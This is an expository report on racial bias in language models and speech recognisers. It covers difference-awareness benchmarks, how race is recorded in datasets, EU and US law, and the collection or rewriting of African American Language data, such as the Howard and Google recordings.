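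People can accept the employment figures and still disagree about what to do, because that depends on their values. Someone who knows the figures but opposes all race-based help would answer "no additional effort" every time and score 0 on DiffAware. Answers could also depend on the wording, since some questions ask about extra career services, which a person could support while opposing racial preferences in hiring.

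Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this set assumes affirmative action is necessary to correct for past discrimination. They advise users to pick the sets that suit their purpose and generally not to average scores across them. They also cite research linking the belief that no affirmative action is needed to higher levels of prejudice. Even if that link is real, it does not show that the belief is mistaken.

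A low score on a test set about values can therefore mean that a model failed to notice a relevant difference, or that it noticed the difference and applied another principle. Raters can also do either, so a developer needs to tell them which standard to apply.

### Whether models lack the ability

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can recognise relevant group differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. A question about affirmative action requires a model to decide whether a difference matters and what follows from it. They suggest that a model that has to do both at once may answer that everyone should be treated the same.

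They therefore split the task in two. Their prompt first describes two principles from the philosopher John Rawls, that everyone should have equal basic liberties and that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. The model outputs "liberty" if group membership shouldn't matter in the situation and "difference" if it should, and then answers the question.

In October 2026 the team reported results for ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four sets about values. The two-step prompt scored highest of the five methods on DiffAware in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and set. DiffAware covers only the questions that call for a distinction, so the next table, which averages the ten models' published scores, also gives the share of all questions they answered correctly.

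| Set | DiffAware, direct question | DiffAware, two steps | All correct, direct question | All correct, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33.0% | 52.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Harmful phrases | 24.1% | 53.2% | 60.0% | 71.9% |
| Affirmative action | 56.8% | 85.0% | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| Cultural appropriation | 42.9% | 54.3% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

The prompt clearly helped with the two sets about harm. On affirmative action, DiffAware rose by 28 points while overall accuracy hardly changed, because the models made more distinctions both where the benchmark counts them as correct and where it does not. Eight of the ten models answered "difference" to over 96% of these questions in the first step, although that answer was correct for only half. GPT-5.6 Luna's overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 51.9%.

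Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and say that the shortcut has moved from the second step to the first. When they gave the models the correct label in place of the models' own, average accuracy on affirmative action rose to about 77%. The models could often act on a correct judgment about whether group membership mattered, but most could not reliably make that judgment themselves.

Their results also give evidence that models do not generally default to equal treatment. The published scores imply that four of the ten models never chose the equal-treatment option on the 1,000 questions where it was correct, when asked directly about harmful assumptions.

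The team looked for the tendency inside seven models by identifying neurons that became more active after the label for equal treatment or the label for difference. When the models answered directly, six of them showed more activity in the equal-treatment neurons on over 70% of the questions. Disabling 100 of the identified neurons in each layer lowered performance far more than disabling 100 random ones, so the identified neurons affect the answers.

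The balance of activity predicts a model's answers poorly. In Llama 3.1, the balance leaned towards equal treatment on 1,963 of 2,000 questions. Yet on affirmative action, the model picked one group in about 60% of the cases where the benchmark called for equal treatment.

### How datasets record race

Developers who want to check for racial bias usually need some information about race. As Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues explain, "race" can refer to a person's physical features, how others classify them, how they see themselves, or their ancestry, and these do not always agree. Researchers studying how landlords react to applicants need to know how others classify the applicants, while those studying whether people feel that a system respects them are better served by asking people to describe their own race.

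Self-report records how people identify themselves and lets them decline to answer. The answers still depend on the options offered, so someone with one Black and one Asian parent may have to leave out half their background. If people from one group decline more often, the dataset will undercount them. Self-report also creates a sensitive record. A file that lists race, age, occupation and town may identify someone from a small local group, even without a name.

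Most web text is not labelled by race, so researchers sometimes infer race from names, neighbourhoods or dialect. Names and dialect are both unreliable. Many Black Americans have names that are also common among white Americans, and people can take a new surname when they marry.

Even a fairly accurate tool for inferring race makes many mistakes when the group is small. Suppose 5% of 100,000 contributors are Black. A tool that recognises 80% of them and mislabels 5% of everyone else would correctly label 4,000 people as Black, along with 4,750 who are not. More than half of the labels would be wrong. Inference also labels people by race without their knowledge, so they cannot correct mistakes.

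Researchers sometimes judge a person's race from a photograph or biography. Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues did this to count the white members of a scholarly academy, but said they didn't recommend the method in general. The method records how one observer sees a person, and another observer may disagree.

Census categories let researchers compare a dataset with a population, but each country chooses its own. US labour statistics, which Wang and colleagues used for their questions on occupations, treat Asian, Black and white as races and Hispanic as a separate ethnicity, so a person can count as both Black and Hispanic. Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues instead list Hispanic among the common racial categories. In 2024 the US government decided to add a category for Middle Eastern and North African people, whom its statistics had counted as white. France does not collect data on race in its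 census.

For some purposes a developer can avoid recording race, for instance by asking raters only whether they speak AAL. But the answer may still reveal a rater's race, so it needs similar protection.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveals racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, certain scientific research, or a substantial public interest set out in law. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the protection extends to data from which someone can deduce a sensitive characteristic, so inferring race from names instead of asking for it doesn't avoid the rule. Anonymous text falls outside the GDPR, but a post with a username often isn't anonymous.

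The EU's AI Act of 2024 originally let companies that develop high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, process data on people's race to find and correct bias. Most general assistants aren't high-risk, so their developers couldn't rely on this permission. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, replaced the permission with a new Article 4a, which also covers other AI systems and models and the organisations that use them.

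For these systems, Article 4a applies only to bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The use of the data must also be strictly necessary. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that it be necessary, but the Council and the European Parliament both made the test stricter, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. In a joint opinion in January, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping the stricter test, according to the National Law Review.

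The developer must also show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The reward-model tests by Mire and colleagues lend some support to this claim for AAL, because a bias that appeared with machine-translated text largely disappeared with text written by people. A developer who relied on the translations could have tried to correct the wrong problem.

Article 4a also prohibits developers from giving anyone else the data or access to it, and requires them to delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A developer therefore can't rely on Article 4a to publish a dataset that links identifiable raters to their race, and would need another legal basis, such as the raters' explicit consent. Deletion also makes it harder for the developer to repeat an audit after the next update, and for outsiders to check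 the original one.

It is less clear how the article applies to gaps in what a system knows. If an assistant misinterprets AAL and gives worse medical advice, the bias plausibly affects health. If the assistant knows little about Black musicians, a developer may struggle to show that this affects anyone's fundamental rights. It is also uncertain whether a contractor who labels the data counts as another party.

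Article 4a permits such checks on general assistants but doesn't require them. Developers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, but the 2026 regulation postponed these duties. According to Cuatrecasas, they will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. A separate proposal, the Data Omnibus, would amend several EU data protection laws, according to a June briefing by the European Disability Forum (EDF (2026)).

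### The US order on federal purchases

The July 2025 order applies only to language models that the US government buys, and it states that the government should be hesitant to regulate what models do in the private market. The models it buys must be truthful and ideologically neutral. Their developers may not deliberately build ideological judgments into the output unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

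In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), who directs the White House budget office, tells federal agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask sellers for their rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report output that breaks the principles. They may also request the seller's bias tests and details of how the model was trained. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

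The guidance omits the order's reference to DEI from its statement of the neutrality principle. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI, but that the guidance reads more like rules for high-risk contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, has turned the principles into a contract clause. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell, says the March draft named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. The June draft dropped those words but kept the requirement of neutrality. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the GSA then issued the clause on October 1, before formal rulemaking.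 Robles (2026) says in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that it takes effect on October 19.

The order does not forbid developers from collecting AAL or recording raters' dialects. Data that helps a model understand the tenant's message makes its answers more accurate, which fits the truthfulness requirement. Changing the racial mix of people in a model's output is much riskier, because the order lists manipulating racial representation as part of DEI.

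Training examples about racism are harder to judge. One of the replies that Sun and colleagues used to fine-tune Llama 3 attributed unequal treatment at work to corporate bias. An official might see such a reply as accurate information or as promoting the concept of systemic racism, which the order names. A developer could reduce the risk by publishing how the data was chosen, since the order tells the budget office to let sellers disclose ideological judgments in documentation.

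A coalition that includes the privacy group EPIC argues that "ideological neutrality" has no definition and that the government could use its own tests to put political pressure on developers. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the principles were also among the technology industry's objections to the June draft. Hickok (2026) criticises the budget office's guidance for the opposite reason, that it lets sellers evaluate themselves.

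The order could still affect systems sold to the public, since a developer may prefer to train one model for all its customers. Agencies may also ask sellers about any changes made to comply with another government's rules. These changes could include bias corrections required by the EU's AI Act.

### US discrimination law

No US federal law deals specifically with racial labels in training data. Privacy laws in some states, including Virginia and Colorado, require companies to get consent before processing personal data that reveals racial or ethnic origin. Otherwise, the legal risk depends mainly on whether a developer treats people differently because of their race.

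In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions. Wang and colleagues see the ruling as part of a legal shift towards ignoring group differences, but note that it doesn't necessarily prohibit algorithms that take race into account. They add that such rules generally don't apply to generative models. Their account reflects the law at the end of 2024.

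Adding AAL to a corpus differs from the admissions policies the court rejected because it does not give anyone a job, a place or a payment based on race. A public university or government agency that distributed benefits by race would face a much stricter test. It would have to show a compelling purpose and prove that its use of race was narrowly designed to serve that purpose.

Employment law applies more directly to companies. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race. Wang and colleagues mention an exception for characteristics that a job genuinely requires, but the statute limits that exception to religion, sex and national origin, so an employer can't use it to justify hiring only Black raters.

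Title VII also covers practices that look neutral but disproportionately exclude people of one race without a business need. An employer whose screening system misreads AAL could face a claim even if the system never received the applicants' race. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but individuals can still sue.

Many raters are contractors, whom Title VII generally doesn't protect. But Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866, forbids racial discrimination in making contracts. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on it to block a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women. A developer who pays only Black people to write dialogues could face a similar challenge, though the ruling did not concern data collection or research. It is also uncertain how courts would treat racial quotas for a study that needs to compare answers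 from several groups.

Requiring raters to understand AAL carries less risk, because the skill is relevant to the work and people of any race can have it. A court might still object if the developer used the requirement simply as a substitute for race.

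## Collecting new data with racial communities

Filters and raters can only work with text already collected. If that text contains little everyday African American Language (AAL) or few conversations about race, a developer has to find or record more. US and European laws mostly allow this, though choosing or paying people by race can be legally risky.

### The 2018 proposal

Schlesinger and colleagues proposed that developers build "diverse and racially-conscious databases" of dialogue. The databases would include talk about history, conversations with children about being a person of colour in their home town, and conversations with white adults about living in a world that privileges whiteness. They would also cover music, books and public figures, so that a chatbot could recognise its users' references. The proposal also includes many languages and communities that switch between languages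 as they talk.

The idea was to train a chatbot on a large amount of respectful conversation before releasing it to the public. This data would have diluted the abuse that a system like Tay learned from its users, but it would not have stopped a coordinated attack.

A model trained to predict every word of a conversation in which one person challenges another's racist remark would learn the remark as well as the challenge. Developers can now avoid this during supervised fine-tuning by treating the remark as the prompt and training the model only on the reply. Schlesinger and colleagues did not discuss such details.

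They thought the work needed only money, time, infrastructure and labour, which technology companies have plenty of, and no new research. They compared it to Joy Buolamwini's effort to collect images of people with a wider range of skin colours for face recognition. They also warned against treating collection as menial work, and wanted developers to consider who does it and who profits.

They oppose fully automatic collection, arguing that it reproduces whatever kind of talk already counts as normal. Google's experience with speech supports this. Heldreth (2023), in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, explains that recordings from the company's products rarely contain natural AAL, because Black users have learned to change how they speak to voice products. Google had used dialect classifiers to look for AAL in its recordings, but found too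 little to solve the problem.

The proposal leaves most practical questions open. It doesn't specify the number of conversations, the rate of pay or any rules on consent or ownership. It also doesn't settle who decides whether a conversation is respectful. That judgment could be hard, since the AAL-speaking raters in the study by Deas and colleagues hardly agreed on which texts reinforced stereotypes. Schlesinger and colleagues describe themselves as representing a small and privileged subset of racial identities, and say they tried not to be prescriptive.

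They also suggested replacing the single general chatbot with a group of specialised ones. When a conversation moved beyond what one chatbot could handle, it would transfer the user to another that specialised in the subject. This requires the first chatbot to detect that it can't handle the conversation. It might do so when a user asks about segregation, but the tenant's message about the landlord looks like an ordinary housing question, and nothing would prompt a chatbot that misread "be coming" to transfer the tenant.

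### From inclusion to anti-racist design

In *Challenges in Designing Racially Inclusive Language Technologies*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2023) call for more than better coverage. In an earlier experiment, they and their colleagues found that frequent speech recognition errors made Black users more self-conscious and lowered their self-esteem and mood. White users showed no such effect.

Wenzel and Kaufman object to how researchers usually collect more speech from Black users to remedy bias. They want researchers to seek data "with" a community rather than from it, and to find out whether the technology is valuable to that community before recording anyone. They also think a narrow focus on datasets draws attention away from discrimination that involves no technology.

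In their view, "inclusion" brings people into a system designed around someone else. They call instead for anti-racist design, which tries to dismantle the structures behind the inequality, and race-positive design, which treats race and culture as a source of ideas. For example, a project to include AAL speakers might record them giving commands to an existing assistant. A race-positive project might first ask them what they would want to talk to an assistant about, and might end up building something other than an assistant as a result.

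It is hard to say when a dataset would meet this standard. Wenzel and Kaufman pose much of it as questions for other researchers and acknowledge that one concrete idea, having a system affirm users' racial identity after it makes errors, still needs validation. Their question about whether a community wants the technology is easier to act on because a developer can ask it before spending any money.

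### The CORAAL interviews

Linguists were recording AAL long before developers wanted it for chatbots. The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which linguists at the University of Oregon first released in 2018, contains interviews from several American communities. Some of the interviews are new, and others come from 1960s fieldwork in Detroit and Washington, DC.

In this kind of interview, a researcher asks about subjects like childhood and the neighbourhood and lets people talk at length, hoping they will stop monitoring their speech. Transcribers then write out the recording and link the text to the audio. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) uses three parts of the corpus, with 80 men and 76 women from Washington and Detroit. Each part covers four age groups and three social classes, so researchers can check whether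 a system fails more often on older or working-class speakers.

CORAAL is free to download for non-commercial use and has become a standard source of AAL for speech research. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes a classifier trained to detect AAL in audio, using a small amount of speech from CORAAL and YouTube as positive examples. The classifier helps select more training data for a speech recogniser.

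That goes far beyond what the earliest participants agreed to. Someone who spoke to a linguist in Detroit in 1966 could not have imagined a speech recogniser being trained on the tape, and many of the speakers have probably died. The corpus makers removed names from the recordings, but people who knew a speaker can still recognise them by their voice and life story. The interviews are also a poor match for conversations with an assistant, because people tell an interviewer about their lives, whereas the tenant wants to know what to do about a landlord.

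*AAVE* (Stanford PACS, 2023), a text corpus compiled at Stanford, shows how difficult it is to rely on published work instead. Stanford PACS presents the corpus as made by speakers of African American Vernacular English for their own community and for developers, but most of the speeches in its leadership collection are Barack Obama's, which are largely in mainstream English. The book collection had 54 titles, many from an archive at the University of Kansas, and was the hardest part to assemble because of copyright. Such a corpus adds Black authors and public figures to the training data, which may help with gaps in cultural knowledge, but would teach a model little about habitual "be".

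### The Howard and Google recordings

Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, set out to record AAL specifically for speech technology in Project Elevate Black Voices, announced in September 2023. Allison Koenecke and colleagues had shown in 2020 that leading speech recognisers made more errors with Black speakers than with white ones. Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025) puts the gap at 22 points for Apple's system and 15 for Amazon's.

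Under the terms Heldreth set out, Google paid for the project, supplied the recording infrastructure, and asked the community for its views. Howard recruited the participants, managed the contractors, and coordinated with other historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs). It would also look after the finished dataset. Earlier projects to collect data from underrepresented groups had often used outside vendors who did not always know the culture.

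The team began recruiting with public events in several cities, where local Black panellists discussed Black culture and AI. According to Howard University, Lucretia Williams, who led the project there, wanted people to be able to ask "uncomfortable questions regarding data privacy". At the end of each event, the team invited people to sign up for three weeks of recording. The Hilltop's *Howard And Google Partner To Improve Speech Recognition for Black Users* adds that the team worked with other HBCUs and Black churches, from California to the Deep South.

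Holding a discussion before asking for consent gives people a better chance to refuse than a website form does. But recruiting this way favours people who attend such events or belong to a church or university network. It probably misses people who distrust both Google and universities, and they may speak differently.

More than 530 African Americans from 32 states took part. They answered questions such as "What are your hobbies?" and received up to $599 each, Washingtonian reports. The project collected about 600 hours of speech, or some 68 minutes per person. If everyone had received the full amount, participants would have earned around $530 per recorded hour, though answering also took time that the recordings don't include. The $599 limit probably reflects US tax rules, which at the time generally required payers to report payments of $600 or more. Staying below that threshold would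 also have spared the project from collecting tax numbers.

A Black-owned company transcribed the recordings. A recogniser learns to produce whatever the transcriber wrote, including mistakes, and a transcriber who doesn't know AAL might change the tenant's "be coming" to "is coming". Black ownership doesn't guarantee that a company's transcribers know AAL, so the guides to AAL that Howard's language experts worked on with the transcription vendors may have mattered more. David Green, one of those experts, told Heldreth that AAL is "not something people always want to share", and that his team helped participants draw on experiences that would bring out their regional dialects. This prompting makes the speech more useful for training but perhaps less typical of how the participants usually talk to a device.

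### Who controls the recordings

Howard University owns the dataset and decides who may license it. It released the first version only to researchers at HBCUs and put off deciding about other users. The original terms, however, gave Google a licence to use the data commercially. Gloria Washington, the Howard professor who leads the research with Heldreth, told The Hilltop that the recordings are on campus servers. Howard's researchers are also using the recordings to study how to tell real voices from faked ones.

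The Hilltop, Howard's student newspaper, reported that only Google was using the dataset so far, though this may mean only that no other company was. Howard was discussing rules of use with other large companies and hoped to earn money from licences. It also planned a consortium to record more speakers, including in states with small Black populations such as Arizona. In October, Hill (2026) reported in *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices* that Howard and Google were using the recordings to improve speech recognition.

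This arrangement gives a Black institution a say over data that Google would otherwise have owned, but the participants don't own the data. Somebody in Alabama who recorded for three weeks depends on Howard University in Washington to judge which uses are acceptable, and Howard has its own reasons to sell licences. Letting a board of participants vote on each new licence would be closer to community ownership, though it would be slower and might discourage buyers.

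Restricted access also makes research harder to check. Outsiders can download CORAAL and test a claim about it, but they need the university's permission to do the same with Howard's recordings. One way around this would be to train a recogniser on the Howard speech and publish its error rates on CORAAL. That would also show whether the benefit extends to people and places the project did not record.

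### How far 600 hours would go in a text corpus

At 150 words a minute, 600 hours of continuous speech come to about 5.4 million words. That is plenty for testing a system and useful for adapting a speech recogniser, but it would make up only about 0.0005% of a pretraining corpus of a trillion words. The table shows how much speech a developer would need for larger shares, assuming the same amount of speech per person as in the Howard project and the maximum payment of $599.

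| Share of a trillion-word corpus | Hours of speech | Participants | Maximum payments to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% (the Howard recordings) | 600 | 530 | $317,000 |
| 0.01% | 11,000 | 9,800 | $5.9 million |
| 0.1% | 111,000 | 98,000 | $59 million |

Collecting the amount in the last row would add about as much text as the small share of most open corpora that Deas and colleagues' classifier labelled AAL, and all of it would be real speech from people who had agreed to provide it. The largest developers could afford this, which supports Schlesinger and colleagues' claim that resources are not the obstacle. Finding 98,000 willing people and transcribing their speech accurately would be much harder. A developer may not need this much speech, because a few million words might have much of the same effect if they were used late in training or repeated many times.

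The recordings are also limited in content. Answers about hobbies can teach a system the sounds and sentence structure of AAL, but they contain few of the conversations about race that the 2018 proposal asked for and no assistant replies to learn from.

### Collections in other languages

The clearest measurements of what new recordings can achieve come from Africa. *WAXAL* (2026) describes more than 14,100 hours of speech in 27 languages, collected with African universities and community organisations. For the speech recognition part, participants described pictures in their own words instead of reading sentences aloud, which avoids pushing them towards a written standard. Transcribers wrote out 2,340 hours in 19 languages, about 123 hours per language on average.

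Researchers judge a recogniser by its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

A speech recogniser's word error rate is the number of words it replaces with wrong ones, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words the person said. Further training on the WAXAL recordings cut the average rate by up to 58% for OpenAI's Whisper, 56% for a small Google model and 17% for a third system. A 58% cut would take a recogniser from 50 errors per 100 words to 21. The test speakers did not appear in the training data, and the gains carried over to three other test sets.

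A similar amount of AAL speech would probably bring a smaller gain, because recognisers already handle much of what English speakers say in any dialect. These are also languages rather than racial groups, and most of their speakers live in countries where they are not a racial minority.

The error rate counts every wrong word equally. If the tenant says "My landlord be coming in my apartment" and the recogniser writes "is" for "be", one word in seven is wrong. Writing "comin" for "coming" gives the same error rate of 14%, but only the first error changes the meaning from a habit to a single visit. *WAXAL* addresses this by using a language model to judge whether each transcript keeps the speaker's intent. For AAL, that model would have to interpret habitual "be" correctly.

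Anyone can download the WAXAL data, including companies that contributed nothing to it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, instead shares data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires users to respect Māori values and pass any benefits back to Māori people. In 2018 it asked people to read sentences aloud in te reo Māori, and about 2,500 recorded some 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser.

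The Māori licence covers only the data Te Hiku holds. OpenAI trained Whisper on web audio that included more than a thousand hours of Māori speech, and Te Hiku's staff objected that nobody had asked permission. Even when a community controls the data it has carefully collected, developers can take rougher data from the internet.

Funding for this work has grown. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) reports support that helped more than 170 new language communities join Mozilla's Common Voice project, and funding for new datasets in 11 African languages. The Associated Press article *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* reports that in September 2026 the foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to make AI more accessible in underrepresented languages. Programmes organised by language could easily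 overlook African American Language, since a funder may count its speakers as already served by English.

### Aisha, a chatbot built on Black sources

Onyx Impact, a Black-owned US non-profit, launched a chatbot called Aisha on June 25, 2026. Kia Sims, a manager there, says that the white perspective is the default on other platforms, while Aisha has "the Black perspective, Black news and sources curated in the feed". She calls its approach "Black forward, but not exclusive" in AFRO American Newspapers' *Introducing Aisha* (2026).

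Accounts differ on how the system uses Black sources. Diallo (2026), in *Aisha*, describes it as trained on them, which would mean the sources had changed the model itself. The alternative is retrieval, as in Google's AI Overviews, where the model only receives passages found for each question.

Aisha probably relies on retrieval, since Sims describes its sources as "curated in the feed" and AFRO American Newspapers states that it typically refers to Black news sites. This evidence is not conclusive, because journalists often use "trained" loosely and a system can combine retrieval and training. Onyx Impact could resolve the question by naming the underlying model and stating whether anyone fine-tuned it.

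The difference affects what Aisha can fix. Retrieval can supply facts that the underlying model never learned, such as the work of a local Black musician or a housing dispute that only a Black newspaper covered. It helps much less with dialect. If the model interprets "be coming" as a single visit, it will probably search for the wrong thing, and a good set of newspapers won't correct that mistake. Most journalism is also in mainstream English, so even training on these sources would add little AAL.

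Aisha's makers do not use people's conversations to train it. This protects users' privacy and rules out the kind of attack that ruined Tay, but Aisha also won't learn from its users, who may write to it in AAL more freely than to other assistants. Onyx Impact could ask some users for permission to keep particular conversations and pay them.

### Understanding a dialect and speaking it

Users who want a system to understand AAL may not want it to answer in AAL. In 2025, Sarah Finch and colleagues asked AAL speakers to evaluate chatbots that used AAL and chatbots that used standard English. The AAL versions often did worse in text, but in speech, an African American voice and some features of AAL improved the ratings.

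The evaluators of the text were reacting to a language model's imitation of AAL, so the result doesn't show that AAL speakers dislike their own variety. A model that overuses a few features can sound like someone doing an impression. The evaluators may also have seen AAL as a way to talk with friends and family, and expected a program to write like a bank or a doctor's office. The better ratings for spoken chatbots suggest that the setting matters.

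Developers can use these recordings to teach a system to interpret AAL without teaching it to produce AAL, for example by pairing AAL prompts with replies in mainstream English during fine-tuning. Users who want replies in AAL could ask for them.

Systems that imitate Black people can cause offence. In November 2026 Nuance Labs faced a backlash over Emma, a lifelike avatar with the appearance, expressions and mannerisms of a Black woman. Critics called it "digital blackface", a term for putting on a Black identity online as a kind of costume (Hill, 2026, *Critics Call Nuance Labs’ AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface*). Data from real speakers might make an imitation more accurate, but this would not satisfy people who object to a company performing a Black identity at all. A data licence can address that objection more directly by allowing speech recognition but forbidding synthetic voices.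 Howard controls its recordings, so it can set such terms for new licensees.

People may also think less of a system because of who supplied its data. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz reported in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2026 that people gave less demanding work to AI systems described as trained on data from Black and Latino adults. The description alone can therefore lower people's expectations. This is awkward for a project such as Aisha, which presents its Black sources as its main attraction, although the people who choose Aisha presumably value those sources.

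A developer could avoid the stigma by adding the new data to a general assistant without advertising it. But contributors might then get no credit, and outsiders could not check whether the developer had kept its promises to contributors. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the sources in the technical documentation but not use them to label the product.

### Extraction and surveillance

Data collection is extractive when the people who supply the data bear the burdens and others get most of the benefit. Williams told Washingtonian that researchers in vulnerable communities often gain more than the participants do, and paying participants was part of Howard University's response. Still, each participant received a single payment, while Google can use the recordings for years in products it sells. Chase Howard, a student quoted by The Hilltop, wants the partnership to bring internships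 and a role for Howard students in such projects. The university could use licensing income to fund some of this.

Participants could also benefit directly, since their phones would recognize their speech more accurately. Williams gives the example of someone who has to call for help by voice and can't switch to mainstream English. This benefit answers the charge of extraction only to the extent that recognition improves, which is one reason to publish error rates for Black speakers before and after training.

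Surveillance is a harder concern to address because it becomes easier as the technology improves. A recogniser that handles AAL well makes it cheaper to transcribe and search recorded phone calls, including calls from prisons, where Black Americans are over-represented. Wenzel and Kaufman complain that privacy researchers and inclusive design researchers seldom work together, and ask designers to weigh a system's usefulness against this risk. For some communities, it might be better not to improve the recogniser.

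Howard protects the recordings by keeping them on campus servers and can refuse to license them, but these measures don't automatically control a recogniser trained on them. Once Google has improved a product with the data, any customer of that product can use the improvement unless the licence or Google's own terms forbid it. Deleting a participant's recording would not undo the training. To remove its influence reliably, Google would have to retrain the recogniser without it, so participants who are promised that they can withdraw need to be told what will happen to models already trained on their recordings.

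## Changing existing data and choosing raters

Recording new speakers takes time and depends on their trust. A developer can also alter or repeat text it already holds, adjust its filters, or change who rates the replies and how their ratings count. Most of these methods cost little. Few researchers have tested them on racial bias, so much of the evidence comes from studies of gender, religion, national varieties of English, and languages with little available text.

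### Swapping names and group terms

In counterfactual augmentation, a developer lists matching words for different groups and swaps them in sentences from the training data. A dialogue in which DeShawn asks how to dispute a rent increase would get a copy in which Jake asks the same question and receives the same reply. A model trained on both is less likely to link either name with a particular answer. Some developers keep both versions, while others replace the original so that the dataset doesn't grow. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) describes name swapping as a way to deal with biases attached to names.

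Simple word swaps often produce nonsense. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) compared two swapping methods on 50 million tokens of news, Wikipedia and other web text. The simple method swapped listed words in a sentence half the time. The more careful method skipped sentences about politics or history, usually let a language model choose the replacement word, and had a model check the result. One person judged whether 100 of each method's decisions were correct, including decisions to leave a sentence unchanged.

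| Attribute | Correct decisions, simple method | Correct decisions, careful method | Sentences changed, simple method | Sentences changed, careful method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 38% | 16% |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 34% | 2% |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 30% | 6% |

The team did not test race, which probably behaves more like religion than gender. "He" and "she" appear in sentences on any subject, but writers tend to mention religion, and often race, only when it matters to the subject. Swapping "Black" and "white" in a sentence about who could eat at a lunch counter in 1955 would falsify history. Names are easier to swap, though the result can be odd if the rest of the text also signals race.

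Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the text they had balanced for gender. They also fine-tuned the same models on unaltered text, a control many earlier studies left out. Much of the apparent improvement also appeared in the control. On RedditBias, where a value nearer zero is better, the largest model scored −1.16 after training on unaltered text and −1.41 after training on simple swaps. In a sentence-completion test about occupations, careful swapping reduced the bias towards men in stereotypically male jobs but increased the bias towards women in stereotypically female ones.

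Swapping also builds the race-blind standard into the data, so the developer has to leave out dialogues where the group should change the answer, such as one that includes Wang and colleagues' question about who should avoid wearing a war bonnet.

### Adding dialect versions of dialogues

A developer can rewrite the user's side of an existing dialogue in another dialect and keep the reply. The tenant's message could then appear in both African American Language (AAL) and mainstream English, followed each time by the same advice about repeated entry. Rule-based translation is the cheapest way to do this, but it can damage the text, as it did in the reward-model tests by Mire and colleagues.

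For *DialectLLM* (2026), Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues first had native speakers, who were linguists where possible, check each rule. The reviewers rated how common each feature was in their variety, and the team turned the rating into a probability of using the feature: 100% for pervasive features, 60% for common ones, 30% for very rare ones and zero for absent ones. A language model then applied the grammar rules one at a time, because models given all the rules at once tended to slip back into standard American grammar.

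The reviewers also marked which features an assistant should use. For some varieties, they rejected up to 90% of the grammatical features in the standard reference database. Other native speakers later compared replies using the features suited to users with replies using those suited to assistants. They preferred the assistant versions in about 81% of pairs and the user versions in 4%. This supports teaching a system to understand a dialect without making it imitate it.

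Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the new dialogues raised its accuracy at identifying the variety of English in naturally occurring text from 38.9% to 58.3%. The result is encouraging because the test text came from people rather than a program. However, the training included practice at naming dialects, and a model that can label a message as Nigerian English may still misread what the writer wants. The dataset covers nine national varieties, and the only American one is standard American English, so a model trained on it would learn nothing directly about AAL.

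Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tested models on AAL in *DiaLLM*. They further pretrained three models on about 20 million tokens from 18 national and regional varieties of English, then applied ordinary instruction tuning. The table shows the models' scores on a set of language-understanding tasks and on a version with the questions converted into AAL.

| Model | Mainstream, before | Mainstream, after | AAL, before | AAL, after | Gap before | Gap after |
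|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 65.6 | 12.3 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 43.8 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 43.7 | 10.0 | 7.1 |

The gap shrank in every model, but only Qwen became much better at AAL. Gemma's AAL and mainstream scores both fell, and its gap narrowed because the mainstream score fell further. Even Qwen's gain is hard to attribute to the dialect text, because the model's AAL score had dropped to 50.3 after the extra pretraining and rose only with the instruction tuning, which had no dialect content. The main comparison has no model that received the instruction tuning alone.

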